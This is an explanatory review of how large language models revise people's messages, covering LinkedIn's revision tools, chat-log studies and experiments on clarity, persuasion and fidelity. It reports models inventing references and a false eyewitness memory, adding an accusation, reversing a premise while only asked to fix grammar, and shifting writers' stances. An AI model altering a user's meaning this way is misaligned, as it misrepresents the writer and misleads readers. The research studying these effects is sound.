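# Using large language models to revise one's own messages: effects on clarity, engagement and persuasion

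## What it means to have a model revise a message

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reword a message that a person has written. People use them this way on social media posts, work emails, complaints, petitions and political comments, often over several rounds. This is one form of AI-mediated communication, in which an AI system writes, changes or explains part of a message between people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model has helped LinkedIn members improve their posts before publishing them, and how a model on X adds context to other people's posts for readers.

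In revision, a writer has a model rewrite text they have already written. In drafting, the model writes the text from a short instruction, a rating or notes. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested both in one experiment. Each participant rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, listed reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a full paragraph. A model then wrote its own paragraph from one of these three. A model given only the rating has to make up every reason, while one given the paragraph can work from the writer's reasons, order and wording, although it can still drop any of them. The model's version changed readers' impressions of the writer even when the model had the full paragraph, but less than when it had only the rating or the bullet points. Results about drafting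 are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect of revision will be.

The spelling checker is at the other extreme. It compares words with a list and marks only those that don't match. Revision covers the wide range in between, where the person supplies the content and the model may change every word.

### One post, revised five ways

Suppose a hospital worker writes this in a neighbourhood group:

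> The council has cut the number 14 bus after 7pm. I finish work at the hospital at 8 so now I walk 40 minutes home in the dark. Nobody asked us. I think there reply to the complaints was a disgrace and they should put the late bus back.

Proofreading corrects errors and stops. It turns "there" into "their", and perhaps adds a comma before "so".

Polishing goes further and changes wording and sentence structure to make the text smoother or more professional, while the content is meant to stay the same:

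> The council has cut all number 14 buses after 7 p.m. My hospital shift ends at 8, so I have to walk home for 40 minutes in the dark. The council didn't consult residents, and its reply to complaints was disgraceful. It should restore the late service.

The revision changes what the message claims, although most people would call it better written. "Nobody asked us" was a grumble on behalf of the writer and some neighbours. The model replaced it with "consulted no residents", a factual claim about the council's procedure that may be false. It also removed "I think", so an opinion now reads as a finding.

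Tone is the attitude that the wording conveys, towards the subject and towards the reader. Here is the post with its tone softened:

> I know budgets are tight, but I was sad to see the number 14 stop running after 7pm. I finish work at the hospital at 8, so I now walk 40 minutes home in the dark. I wish someone had asked us first, and the reply to complaints was disappointing. I hope the council will think about bringing the late bus back.

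The revision removes the anger, which may be what the writer wanted. But it also turns the demand into a hope, and its first few words add a concession about budgets that the writer never made.

Emphasis is a matter of which points come first and get the most room. A model can shift it with hardly any new words:

> Nobody asked us before the council cut the number 14 bus after 7pm, and the reply to the complaints was a disgrace. They should put the late bus back. I finish work at the hospital at 8 and now walk 40 minutes home in the dark.

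Every fact survives. The post is now mainly about consultation, and the walk home has become an illustration at the end.

Framing is the choice of what kind of problem the text presents, and so of which considerations a reader brings to it:

> Hospital staff keep this town going, and the council has left us to walk home in the dark. Since it cut the number 14 after 7pm, I face a 40-minute walk after every shift. Safe travel for key workers is not a luxury. Bring back the late bus.

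The revision turns a complaint about a bus timetable and a high-handed council into an argument about the safety of key workers. It leaves out the point about consultation and the council's reply to complaints.

In practice these changes occur together, because a request to "improve" a text doesn't specify any of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues open with an invented example in which a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education and clicks an improvement button. The new version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The user wanted better prose, but the revision also strengthened the text's stance (how far it is for or against a stated proposition). Real models do this too, and they can shift the position a post expresses on contested political topics.

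### Why "improve" produces a new text

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It computes each piece from the instruction, the original message and whatever it has produced so far. The model therefore uses the original as input to write a new text, rather than editing it as a person edits a document. If a sentence comes through unchanged, the model has copied it out because the next word of the original was the most likely continuation at each step, but it could have produced a different word at any of those steps.

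Models can copy text very accurately, and a narrow instruction makes them more likely to do so. An instruction to "improve" a message sets no limit on what may change, and almost any sentence has a plausible alternative that sounds more fluent. Developers can make a tool behave more like a spelling checker by having the model return a list of corrections, or by having ordinary software mark the differences between the original and the revision. The writer can then see what has changed, but this doesn't guarantee that the changes are harmless. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that models alter meaning even when instructed to correct only the grammar.

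Regeneration explains how much of a message can change, but not why the direction of the changes is fairly consistent. Readers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and far more informative than the same writers' own, and thought the writers were more confident and optimistic. The effects were in the same direction for models from three developers.

Researchers often explain this by the way developers train models on human ratings. A model first learns to predict text in a huge collection of documents. The developer then shows people pairs of answers to the same request, asks which is better, and trains a second model (a reward model) to predict their choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. If raters even slightly prefer answers that look complete, confident and pleasant,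 the adjustment can spread that preference across everything the model writes, including revisions for someone who wanted to sound angry or unsure.

For revision, this is still a hypothesis. Some findings by Röttger and colleagues fit it. Writers usually preferred the AI paragraph to their own, and they accepted the output less often when the team used reward models to reduce distortions that writers objected to. This suggests that people reward such prose when they judge it, but it doesn't show where the models got the tendency. Another possible source is shared training text. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that overlapping internet data may be why models from different families express similar opinions and introduce similar biases. A cleaner test would compare one model's revisions of the same drafts before and after its training on ratings.

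### Where people revise, and LinkedIn's button

A general chatbot is the most flexible tool for revision: the user pastes in a text, writes the instruction and can object to the result. Email and phone software offers quicker ways to revise. Ryan Roslansky, then LinkedIn's chief executive, said in 2025 that he used writing suggestions from Microsoft's Copilot for emails to his boss (Shibu, 2025, *LinkedIn’s AI Writing Tool Isn’t as ‘Popular’ as the CEO Thought*). Apple added commands for proofreading and rewriting selected text to the iPhone in 2024. Some platforms, such as the petition site Change.org, have also put revision buttons next to the box where people write. A button saves effort, but the company writes the instruction behind it. The user may never see how that instruction defines "improve", and the same definition applies to everyone who clicks.

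LinkedIn, which ran the best-known of these buttons, first tested a drafting tool in mid-2023. *LinkedIn Rolls Out Generative AI Tools to Write Posts* (2023) describes a system that produced a draft from a member's explanation of what they wanted to post, with a recommended minimum of 30 words. The Decoder reported that LinkedIn's Keren Baruch called the result "a solid foundation to review, edit and make your own". By June 2025 the company had a tool that polished posts members had already written. Roslansky said it was "not as popular as I thought it would be". He thought this was because members risk professional damage if they are caught posting AI prose on a site that works as a public CV. Tsirtsis and colleagues report that the feature nonetheless stayed in active use for more than two years.

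In the spring of 2026, LinkedIn announced that it would cut the reach of generic AI posts. It said that AI help was acceptable, but "your posts and comments need to represent your voice and your perspectives", as quoted in TechRadar's *LinkedIn is finally set to crack down on AI slop*. ("Slop" is the common term for low-quality AI content.) The announcement was awkward for the company because, as Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* pointed out, its composer still had a large "rewrite with AI" button.

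On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, announced that the company would remove its "enhance your post" tool. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reported the removal and a new button for flagging suspect posts. LinkedIn also withdrew the equivalent tool for private messages and promised a replacement that "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice", according to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*. The post tool disappeared in August. In September, Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, described its successor, which marks each suggested change in a paying member's draft and lets the member decide whether to apply it.

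The press coverage of Srinivasan's announcement quotes no specific reason for dropping the tool, but the general motive is plain enough, since he called slop "a top priority for all of us". SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026) suggests that the tool had probably contributed to the problem, but offers no data. Srinivasan left room for revision, writing that "Many people refine thoughts with AI" (quoted in Constantz, *LinkedIn is Cracking Down on ‘AI Slop’ with New Reporting Tool*, 2026). Some members who commented on his post found it hypocritical to blame users for doing what the site had invited them to do.

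Counts of AI text on LinkedIn don't show how much the button mattered. In a July study, the detection company Pangram flagged about 40% of long posts as fully AI-generated. Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reported a rise from about 30% of posts in March to 42% in July, based on more than 10 million posts seen by people who had installed a detector from another company, GPTZero. Both sets of figures predate the tool's removal, and neither separates LinkedIn's own button from outside chatbots. They also may not separate revision from drafting very well, because a detector analyzes only the wording. If a model has regenerated a whole post, the wording is the model's even when the thought and the facts are the member's.

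### Clarity, engagement, persuasion and fidelity

People who say that a model improved their message may mean its clarity, engagement, persuasion or fidelity. Clarity is how easily readers understand the text. Engagement is what an audience visibly does with it, such as liking, commenting, sharing or signing. Persuasion is a change in a reader's stance or decision caused by reading the message. Fidelity is how closely readers' understanding of the message matches what the writer meant.

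Researchers have to measure clarity, engagement, persuasion and fidelity differently. They can ask readers how clear a message is, and they can count engagement. To measure persuasion, they need a comparison, usually with similar readers who saw another version or no message. To measure fidelity, they need to know both what the writer intended and what impression the reader got.

The bus post shows that a version can do well on one of the four and badly on another. The polished version is clear, but it may misstate what the council did. The version about key workers could get many shares from people who already agreed but fail to persuade a transport official who wants passenger numbers. The softened version might do better with that official but get no attention in the group.

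In CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026), LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, Dan Roth, says members use chatbots to polish their posts, then ask his team why the posts got little engagement. He thinks readers want something more human. His evidence is anecdotal, and LinkedIn also restricts the distribution of posts that its systems classify as low-quality AI content. The posts may therefore have done poorly because readers disliked them or because the feed seldom showed them.

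A revision can make a message more persuasive but less faithful to its writer. Röttger and colleagues found that the more AI writing distorted readers' impression of the writer, the more it persuaded them. Readers may then be responding to someone who seems surer or more extreme than the person who wrote the draft, and a test that measures only persuasion would count this as a success.

The writer's approval doesn't fully establish that a revision is faithful either. Participants in the same research disliked the idea of AI making their political views look more extreme, yet they mostly preferred the AI versions, which tended to do that. But a first draft is only an attempt to say what its writer means. Many of those who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own had, and some of them may have been right. The hospital worker might read the version about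 key workers and realise that safety had been the real grievance all along, or might simply be taken with a stronger argument. Asking the worker afterwards would not show which had happened. It helps to have a record of the writer's position from before the model's text appeared, and the experiment's 0–100 rating provides one.

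## Records of use: what people ask for and how they go back and forth

Most of what researchers know about revision as a habit comes from logs, the stored records of what people type into a chatbot. The broadest picture comes from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by economists at OpenAI and Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, and an automated system sorted the messages by topic. Writing accounted for about 28% of messages. Requests to edit or critique text that the user had supplied made up 10.6% of all messages, against 8% for generating personal messages and similar texts from a prompt, according to the article *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*

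Summaries of the study often quote a larger number. For example, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that about two-thirds of writing tasks involve modifying the user's own text. That figure is too broad to measure revision because, as National Review explained, it includes translating and summarising as well as editing and critiquing. Editing and critiquing alone make up about 38% of writing messages (10.6 out of 28.1). Even that share includes requests for comments without rewriting, and it covers essays and reports as well as emails and posts.

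Writing's share of ChatGPT messages fell from roughly 35% to 24% in the year to mid-2025, but total traffic grew more than fivefold, so the number of writing requests rose nearly fourfold. If editing's share of writing requests stayed the same, ChatGPT was by then receiving over 200 million requests a day to edit or critique text.

These are counts of messages, so someone who sends ten messages about one email is counted ten times, while someone who accepts the first version is counted once. The data end in July 2025 and cover only ChatGPT's consumer product, so they exclude revision done inside email software or through a button like LinkedIn's.

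### What people ask for

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on far fewer logs but quotes many of the requests word for word. Thirty-six undergraduates donated their ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024.

Some requests are only for general improvement ("Make this sentence better"). Others concern length ("make it shorter and more concise"), formality ("write this more professionally") or a single word ("dont say improved, make it like worked or somethin better"). Students also asked for synonyms or whether a sentence was grammatical, which left the writing to them.

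The verb in a request is a poor guide to how much the content will change. One student asked ChatGPT to "reword" a sentence and add facts the student supplied: that $11,000 had gone on food, decorations, tent rentals and hired help. Another request was to "make this longer with better words", followed by one line about attending monthly meetings and discussing new programmes at a library. The request included no other facts, so any further detail had to be padding or invention.

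Shortening can instead remove part of the meaning. One student pasted two sentences into ChatGPT. The first said that an assessment evaluates business results and "how well key business processes are managed". ChatGPT's shorter version said that it "measures business results and process management", which is tighter but leaves out the idea of judging how well the processes are managed. The student made no further request in that conversation.

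Ammari and colleagues print no examples under editing in which a user asks the model to leave the claims alone. They chose the examples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such requests are. The closest request elsewhere in the logs came from a user correcting ChatGPT after it had misunderstood, "keep the whole essay, just reduce the entire word count".

### From one round to the next

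Students often sent editing requests in long sequences as they refined a single passage. Ammari and colleagues don't count these sequences, but two of their examples seem to come from the same one. In the first, the student asks the model to improve a sentence that calls basketball "more than a game played on a hardwood floor with an orange ball". In the second, the student asks it to rephrase a sentence in which basketball "takes on a life of its own" on the court "with an orange sphere". If this is the same passage, the student had probably pasted the model's version back in and asked for another.

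After the first round, the model is largely revising its own text. The person's draft stays in the input as the chat continues, but so does every later version, and an unnoticed early change can easily persist. Suppose the hospital worker with the bus complaint asks for an improvement, then for something shorter, then for something warmer. The shorter version might drop the council's reply to complaints, and the warmer one might thank the council for its hard work. Each version does what the worker asked, but someone who compares it only with the one before may not notice how far the text has moved from the draft.

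The best large-scale source on this pattern is *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025). It analyses 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. A model sorted each follow-up message by type, such as restating the request, asking a question, changing the style or adding content.

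The exchanges were mostly short, with about two follow-ups per session on average and a median of two for Copilot and one for WildChat. Each common type of follow-up appeared in roughly 18–30% of sessions, and people seldom mixed types in one session. But Mysore and colleagues kept only sessions with at least two user messages, so their data can't show how many people take the first version and leave. The average over all writing sessions must therefore be lower.

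Users more often asked for a change of style when the session had begun with a request to improve a text or to write a message, summary or online post. Two of the researchers read these conversations and found that users were often fitting the text to a particular reader or to what they saw as the norms of the setting. Users also asked for shorter text. Mysore and colleagues suggest that this may be because training on human ratings makes models wordy. If so, users make some of these requests to undo the model's own wordiness.

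People added content mainly when the model's text lacked something only they could know, such as a personal story in a speech or a skill in a cover letter. Mysore and colleagues link this to drafting messages and professional documents, but don't list improving an existing text. That makes sense, because people who start with their own draft have usually included those facts already.

When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found that the model had labelled 79% of Copilot follow-ups and 85% of WildChat follow-ups correctly. Most of its mistakes were between changing style, adding content and removing content, the distinctions that matter most for revision.

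Smaller studies have recorded longer exchanges, partly because of how the researchers set them up. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, studied 44 students who used a chatbot for a course project. Revision was one of seven kinds of use. The median student sent three messages and the most active sent 22, but the chatbot ended its substantive replies with a question meant to keep the student thinking.

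For *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova (2025) paid 36 writers to produce an advertisement for a local event with a chatbot and refine it. The writers took between 1 and 18 rounds. Some specified a tone and an audience and then gave targeted instructions, while others asked for several versions and combined them. In a separate questionnaire, 75% of the writers who used AI said they improved its output by prompting repeatedly and specifying the audience. That figure depends on what people remember and choose to report, but the task logs show many writers working this way.

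### Who revises, and why

Writing makes up a larger share of ChatGPT use at work than elsewhere. It accounted for about 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and 52% of those from people in management and business jobs. Chatterji and colleagues also found that work use was more common among educated people in well-paid professions. But by then, over 70% of all messages were unrelated to work. These figures imply that at least half of writing requests were not for a job, but they don't show how many of those were for personal messages, posts or complaints rather than schoolwork or fiction.

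Logs show people's motives only when people state them. In requests to change style, the motive Mysore and colleagues saw most clearly was the reader's expectations. Writers' confidence may matter too. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2026) had 77 college students write an argumentative essay with a version of ChatGPT that recorded their requests. The students' confidence in their own writing predicted how often they used ChatGPT.

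There is little evidence on people writing in a second language, though one would expect them to be among the keenest users of revision. Mysore and colleagues included only sessions in English. India accounted for 15% of the Copilot data and the Philippines for 6%, so many of the users probably had another first language, but the logs don't identify them. Jelson and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, RECIPE4U, of English learners revising essays with ChatGPT in class. The learners' requests are mainly about language, as one might expect in a language course.

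Ivanova and colleagues surveyed 301 freelance writers born in 49 countries. More than 90% of those who used AI worked with it mainly in English, which the researchers attributed to English's dominance as a professional language. Some had never tried it in Swahili, Bulgarian or Turkish because they wrongly believed that chatbots didn't support those languages. Writers also rated AI's performance in other languages against a score of 10 for English. French averaged 8.5 and Swahili 7.25, and the one person who rated Yoruba gave it 4. Because these people write for a living, their habits are weak evidence of how someone would use AI to write a complaint to a landlord in a language they learned as an adult.

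### From the chat window to the finished text

A log normally ends with the model's last reply, so it doesn't show whether the user then sent the whole text, took one phrase from it or gave up. Users' closing messages seldom help to settle this. Mysore and colleagues found that explicit approval, explicit complaints and courtesies each appeared in only 1–5% of sessions.

Jelson and colleagues recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting in the editor where students wrote, which let them measure how much of each essay came from ChatGPT. They also sorted every request by what it asked ChatGPT to do, which could be planning, putting ideas into words, reviewing existing text (the closest to revision), or all three. Some students used ChatGPT as an editor or a source of ideas, while others had it write the essay and guided it with further instructions. Students who relied on it for planning or reviewing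 reported a comparable sense of ownership of their essays. But the assignment was to write with ChatGPT, so the study can't show how many students would have chosen to use it.

Ivanova and colleagues also compared each of the freelance writers' final advertisements with the AI version that the writer had chosen to edit. They used a standard measure of text similarity, 2M/T, where M is the total length of the stretches that the two texts share and T is the combined length of both texts. A score of 1 means that the texts are identical. If the texts are equally long, a score of 0.84 means that 84% of the AI version remains in the advertisement.

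The average was 0.84. The researchers classed 58% of the advertisements as needing only minor edits, 16% as needing moderate ones and 25% as needing major rewriting. These writers were not easy to please, since the researchers had picked them partly for their low ratings of AI in other languages or their detailed comments about its behaviour. The result is also consistent with the controlled experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which writers seldom edited the AI text.

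A high score doesn't mean that the writer found little wrong. One writer corrected a factual error about food customs during Ramadan, and another adjusted the formality of the German to suit the event, each by changing only a few words. Ivanova and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a lower limit on how much the writers contributed.

The advertisements were also drafted by a model and then edited by a person, the reverse of having a model revise one's own draft. For that kind of revision, the equivalent measure would be how much of the person's draft remains in the message they send, and none of these studies reports it for everyday messages. They also don't record what recipients thought of the messages. Consumer complaints are one of the few kinds of message for which researchers can see both the text and the outcome.

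## Comparing drafts with revisions: what models change

To see how a model changes messages, researchers take texts that people wrote unaided, preferably before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, have a model revise them, and compare the two versions. The researchers choose the instruction and nobody edits the output, so every difference comes from the model. But the writers have no chance to reject bad changes, so the comparisons show what models produce, which may differ from what people send.

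Some measures are counts of words, syllables, adjectives or merged sentences. To measure sentiment, researchers use software that counts words a dictionary lists as positive or negative, or a trained classifier that scores the whole text. To measure meaning, they mostly use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and places texts with similar content close together. Researchers can then measure the distance between a draft and its revision. They can't tell from this distance which claim changed, or whether the revision altered the writer's position or only the vocabulary.

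### Shorter texts, longer words

*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) uses the widest set of measures, 57 in all. Nearly all of them fall into four linguistic levels: words, sentence structure, meaning, and rhetorical effect. The rest count parts of an argument, such as claims and premises. Huber and Niklaus asked six models to improve student essays and some very short arguments, then dropped the two smallest models because their output was barely legible.

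The remaining models shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average, mainly by merging sentences. The largest model tested, a version of Llama 3.1, merged sentences five or six times in a typical first draft of about 25 sentences, but seldom added or deleted a whole sentence. It also used more words of four to six syllables and fewer short ones.

The short arguments, which averaged about 450 characters, grew by roughly 40%. Huber and Niklaus suggest that the models were adding detail to texts that seemed too thin. Many posts and complaints are about this length or shorter, so padding may be the more common problem when models revise them. That would fit the chat logs, in which people often ask for something shorter.

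These changes don't obviously make a text easier to read. The larger models' revisions scored worse on reading-ease formulas, which penalise long words and long sentences. But the revised essays had a simpler rhetorical structure, with fewer layers of nested points.

Scores for persuasion and coherence rose for almost every model and collection of texts. Huber and Niklaus obtained both scores by prompting language models to act as a strict writing lecturer and mark each text from 1 to 5. The criteria for persuasion were language and rhetoric, treatment of opposing views, credibility and overall effectiveness. A text can improve on all of these without changing any reader's mind, so the persuasion score is more a grade for the writing than a measure of its effect on readers.

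In the only human check, a small one, Huber and Niklaus themselves read 20 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was the revision. They preferred the revision 79% of the time and agreed with each other on about two-thirds of the texts.

The researchers also read ten revisions from each collection closely. Llama usually kept the structure of the original and often added headings. It didn't repair weak reasoning. For example, it left unchanged one student's claim that GPS errors could send a self-driving car down a flight of stairs. When a draft cited references, the model sometimes invented more. In a complaint or petition, where somebody may check the references, invented ones are a worse fault than clumsy prose.

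### Comparison with the writer's own second draft

People change their own texts when they revise, so a change from the draft isn't necessarily a distortion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using a collection of essays from 2021, which also supplied some of the texts for CLEAR. In it, 86 university students wrote an opinion piece about self-driving cars for a local newspaper, received comments from an expert, and wrote a second draft.

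Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' own second drafts. In the main analysis, the models also saw the expert's comments. The study used five instructions: general revision, minimal editing, grammar, completion and expansion. Despite its name, the minimal editing prompt asked for a rewrite of similar length and did not limit how much the model could change. The completion prompt told the model that it had only the first paragraph and should write the rest. The general revision and grammar prompts are therefore the closest to what someone would ask for when revising an email or a post.

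The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. This was measured with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It is zero when the frequencies are identical and rises as they differ more. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the model that changed the essays least, averaged 0.48 under the general instruction, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

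Under the general instruction, the models also used 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns, while the students' own revisions changed the share of each word class by less than 5% in most cases. Much of the drop in pronouns came from removing "I". The students tended to argue from experience, and the models replaced some of this with impersonal argument.

In the embedding plots, the students' essays moved short distances in many directions. The versions from all three models moved further and in roughly the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. This is evidence of homogenisation, in which texts by different people become more alike.

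The plots reduce hundreds of coordinates to the two directions in which the texts vary most, and those directions have no labels. If a model gives every essay fewer pronouns and more abstract nouns, this alone could move them all the same way, so a shared shift doesn't show that the essays came to argue the same thing.

Emotional language also increased. Under the general instruction, positive words became 37–54% more frequent and negative words 24–38%, while the students' own revisions changed most categories by less than 5%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with CLEAR, where English texts became slightly less positive on average. Abdulhai and colleagues counted positive and negative words separately, while Huber and Niklaus used a net score in which they cancel out, so both kinds can increase with little change in the score.

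A text can contain more emotional words without being more emotional. The dictionary used for these counts labels words regardless of context, so a dry sentence about accident risks and safety benefits can score highly. Pronouns and articles usually carry no emotional label, so when a model replaces them with nouns and adjectives, the share of labelled words may rise even if the prose becomes less emotional. This could explain why the same revisions also scored higher for analytical language.

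### What happened to one student's essay

The sample essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' paper show changes that none of these measures would detect. One student's draft opened with a car accident in which friends of the student's roommate, driving to meet them for a birthday, swerved on a slippery road and hit a tree. The draft then listed things that can affect drivers in general, including tiredness and alcohol.

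GPT-5 mini's general revision named "impaired driving judgment" as one of the causes of this accident. Its expanded version added the memory "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt", although the student hadn't been on the trip. By publishing these changes in an opinion piece, the student would be accusing real people in the first case and falsely claiming to be a witness in the second.

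The position changed too. The first draft weighed both sides and ended with the writer wary of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. In the second draft, the student opposed making them popular and added arguments about inattention and lost jobs. GPT-5 mini's version instead supported "the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", although it kept the refusal to buy one.

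The student's second draft therefore changed the stance at least as clearly as the model's did. It kept most of the original sentences word for word, so it would count as a light revision on a measure of wording. The important difference is that the student had decided to change position.

Other essays kept their position after revision. One student wrote that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and all five of GPT-5 mini's versions remained opposed to the cars. But the grammar version weakened the claim to "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" and added an endorsement of continued testing.

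Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models often changed the essays' conclusions and moved them towards support for self-driving cars. For these 86 essays, they back this with examples and give no count of how many changed sides. (Other researchers have counted such shifts on political topics.)

### The grammar edit that reversed a comparison

In one revision made under the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku reversed a student's premise. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The revision reads "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concludes that America is not ready.

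The model replaced "perks" with "benefits" and "cons" with "drawbacks", both reasonable changes for a newspaper. But it also swapped their places, so the student's claim that the advantages are no greater than the disadvantages became a claim that the disadvantages are no greater than the advantages. That is a reason in favour of the cars, but the revised sentence still concludes against them.

The model also made smaller changes nearby. It removed "perhaps", which made a tentative judgement definite. It added a remark about production costs and a condition, "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which assumes that America should adopt the cars eventually. None of these changes corrects grammar, and a writer skimming for commas could easily miss them because the new sentence sounds fine.

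Models asked to fix grammar probably change the meaning less often than the summary of the research implies. According to the summary, models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. But those models also had comments in which the expert could ask for better claims, evidence and reasoning, and a model that acted on the comments had to go beyond grammar.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the grammar instruction without the comments, and the shifts were much smaller. As measured with one embedding model, adding the comments roughly tripled the average shift, from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

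The choice of instruction mattered even more. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.051 and its "minimal" rewrites by 0.240, as measured by a second embedding model and again without comments. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 0.039 and 0.347. A narrow request therefore considerably limits how much a model changes, but it doesn't guarantee that every claim survives, since swapping two nouns can reverse a text's argument while hardly moving its embedding.

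### The trial in which heavy users wrote more neutral essays

No writer was present to accept or reject changes to the 86 essays. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly chose 55 to receive a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. The other 45 wrote without one.

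They then divided the chatbot group by how people had used the chatbot. Twenty-eight were light users, who reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat records supported this. Some had refused to let it write anything. The other 27 were heavy users.

GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral on the idea that money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was nearly 70% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without a chatbot. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without one.

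Participants were randomly given access to the chatbot but chose whether to use it heavily, so this comparison is not fully randomised. Someone without a firm opinion about money may be more likely both to write a neutral essay and to let a model write it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect because half of the 55 made little use of the chatbot.

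One of the printed conversations shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. A heavy user first asked the chatbot for ideas, then told it to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The model wrote the balanced essay the user requested, but the user may have taken that position from the model's earlier list of ideas or held it all along.

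The light users are more relevant to revision than the heavy users. In the printed examples, two of the three light users had written their own draft and pasted it in for comments, while the heavy users had the chatbot draft their essays a paragraph at a time. In the embedding plot, light users' essays were mixed in with those of people who had no chatbot, and the two groups gave similar ratings for voice and creativity. These results show no sign of the shift seen among heavy users, but they can't prove that asking for comments is harmless, because light users also chose their way of working.

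### Different writers, more similar texts

If a model pushes everyone's drafts in one direction, the drafts should become more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this so far in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. They analysed more than 880,000 texts, but models revised only a small part of these. Most were Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, which the researchers used to track changes in writing since 2018.

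For the main revision test, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 of the stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them. They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five features such as how varied its vocabulary is and how far apart grammatically linked words stand. They then calculated the variance of the scores:

variance = (1/N) × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²

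Here N is the number of texts, cᵢ is the score of one text and c̄ is the average score. If all the texts were equally complex, the variance would be zero.

Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21–50%. Because variance uses squared distances, this means the typical distance from the average shrank by about 11–29%. They tested each model with two instructions on both kinds of text. The variance fell by roughly the reported 21–50% in nine of these twelve combinations and by less in two. In the last, where Llama 3 was told to improve the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by about 23%.

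Results for other kinds of writing were mixed. Speeches from the US Congress became more alike with all three models, and Facebook posts did so in most tests. But people's written reactions to news stories showed no reliable change with any of the models, and GPT-3.5 did not make students' stream-of-consciousness essays more alike under either of the two main instructions. Some personal writing may therefore keep more of its variety than the headline figure suggests.

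The historical data fit the idea that AI use is making writing more uniform, but they are weaker evidence. Variance began a sustained decline in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. Changes in the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written helped to predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. Even where they did, some other cause could have affected both.

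Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the lost variety had carried information about the writers. They trained software to guess a writer's age group, gender, personality and other traits from the original texts, then ran it on the rewritten ones. Its accuracy score fell by about 6 points out of 100 on average. For age group, it fell from 35 to 26, barely above the 24 expected from random guessing.

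When the software was wrong, it also more often classified the writers as older, male and less empathetic, and the writers of congressional speeches as Democrats. These classifications don't show how human readers would see the writers, which other researchers have tested directly.

### Whether the meaning survives

Findings on whether models change the meaning of a text appear to conflict. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), summarizing work by Sourati and colleagues, reports that models make writing styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning". Abdulhai and colleagues write that models "consistently alter the intended meaning". Huber and Niklaus used some of the same student essays but found no significant change in meaning in the sample they read.

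Sourati and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when both point in exactly the same direction. It was above 0.95 in 87% of their comparisons. Four of the researchers also read 20 Reddit stories alongside the rewritten versions and rated how similar the information was. The average rating was 2.97 out of 3.

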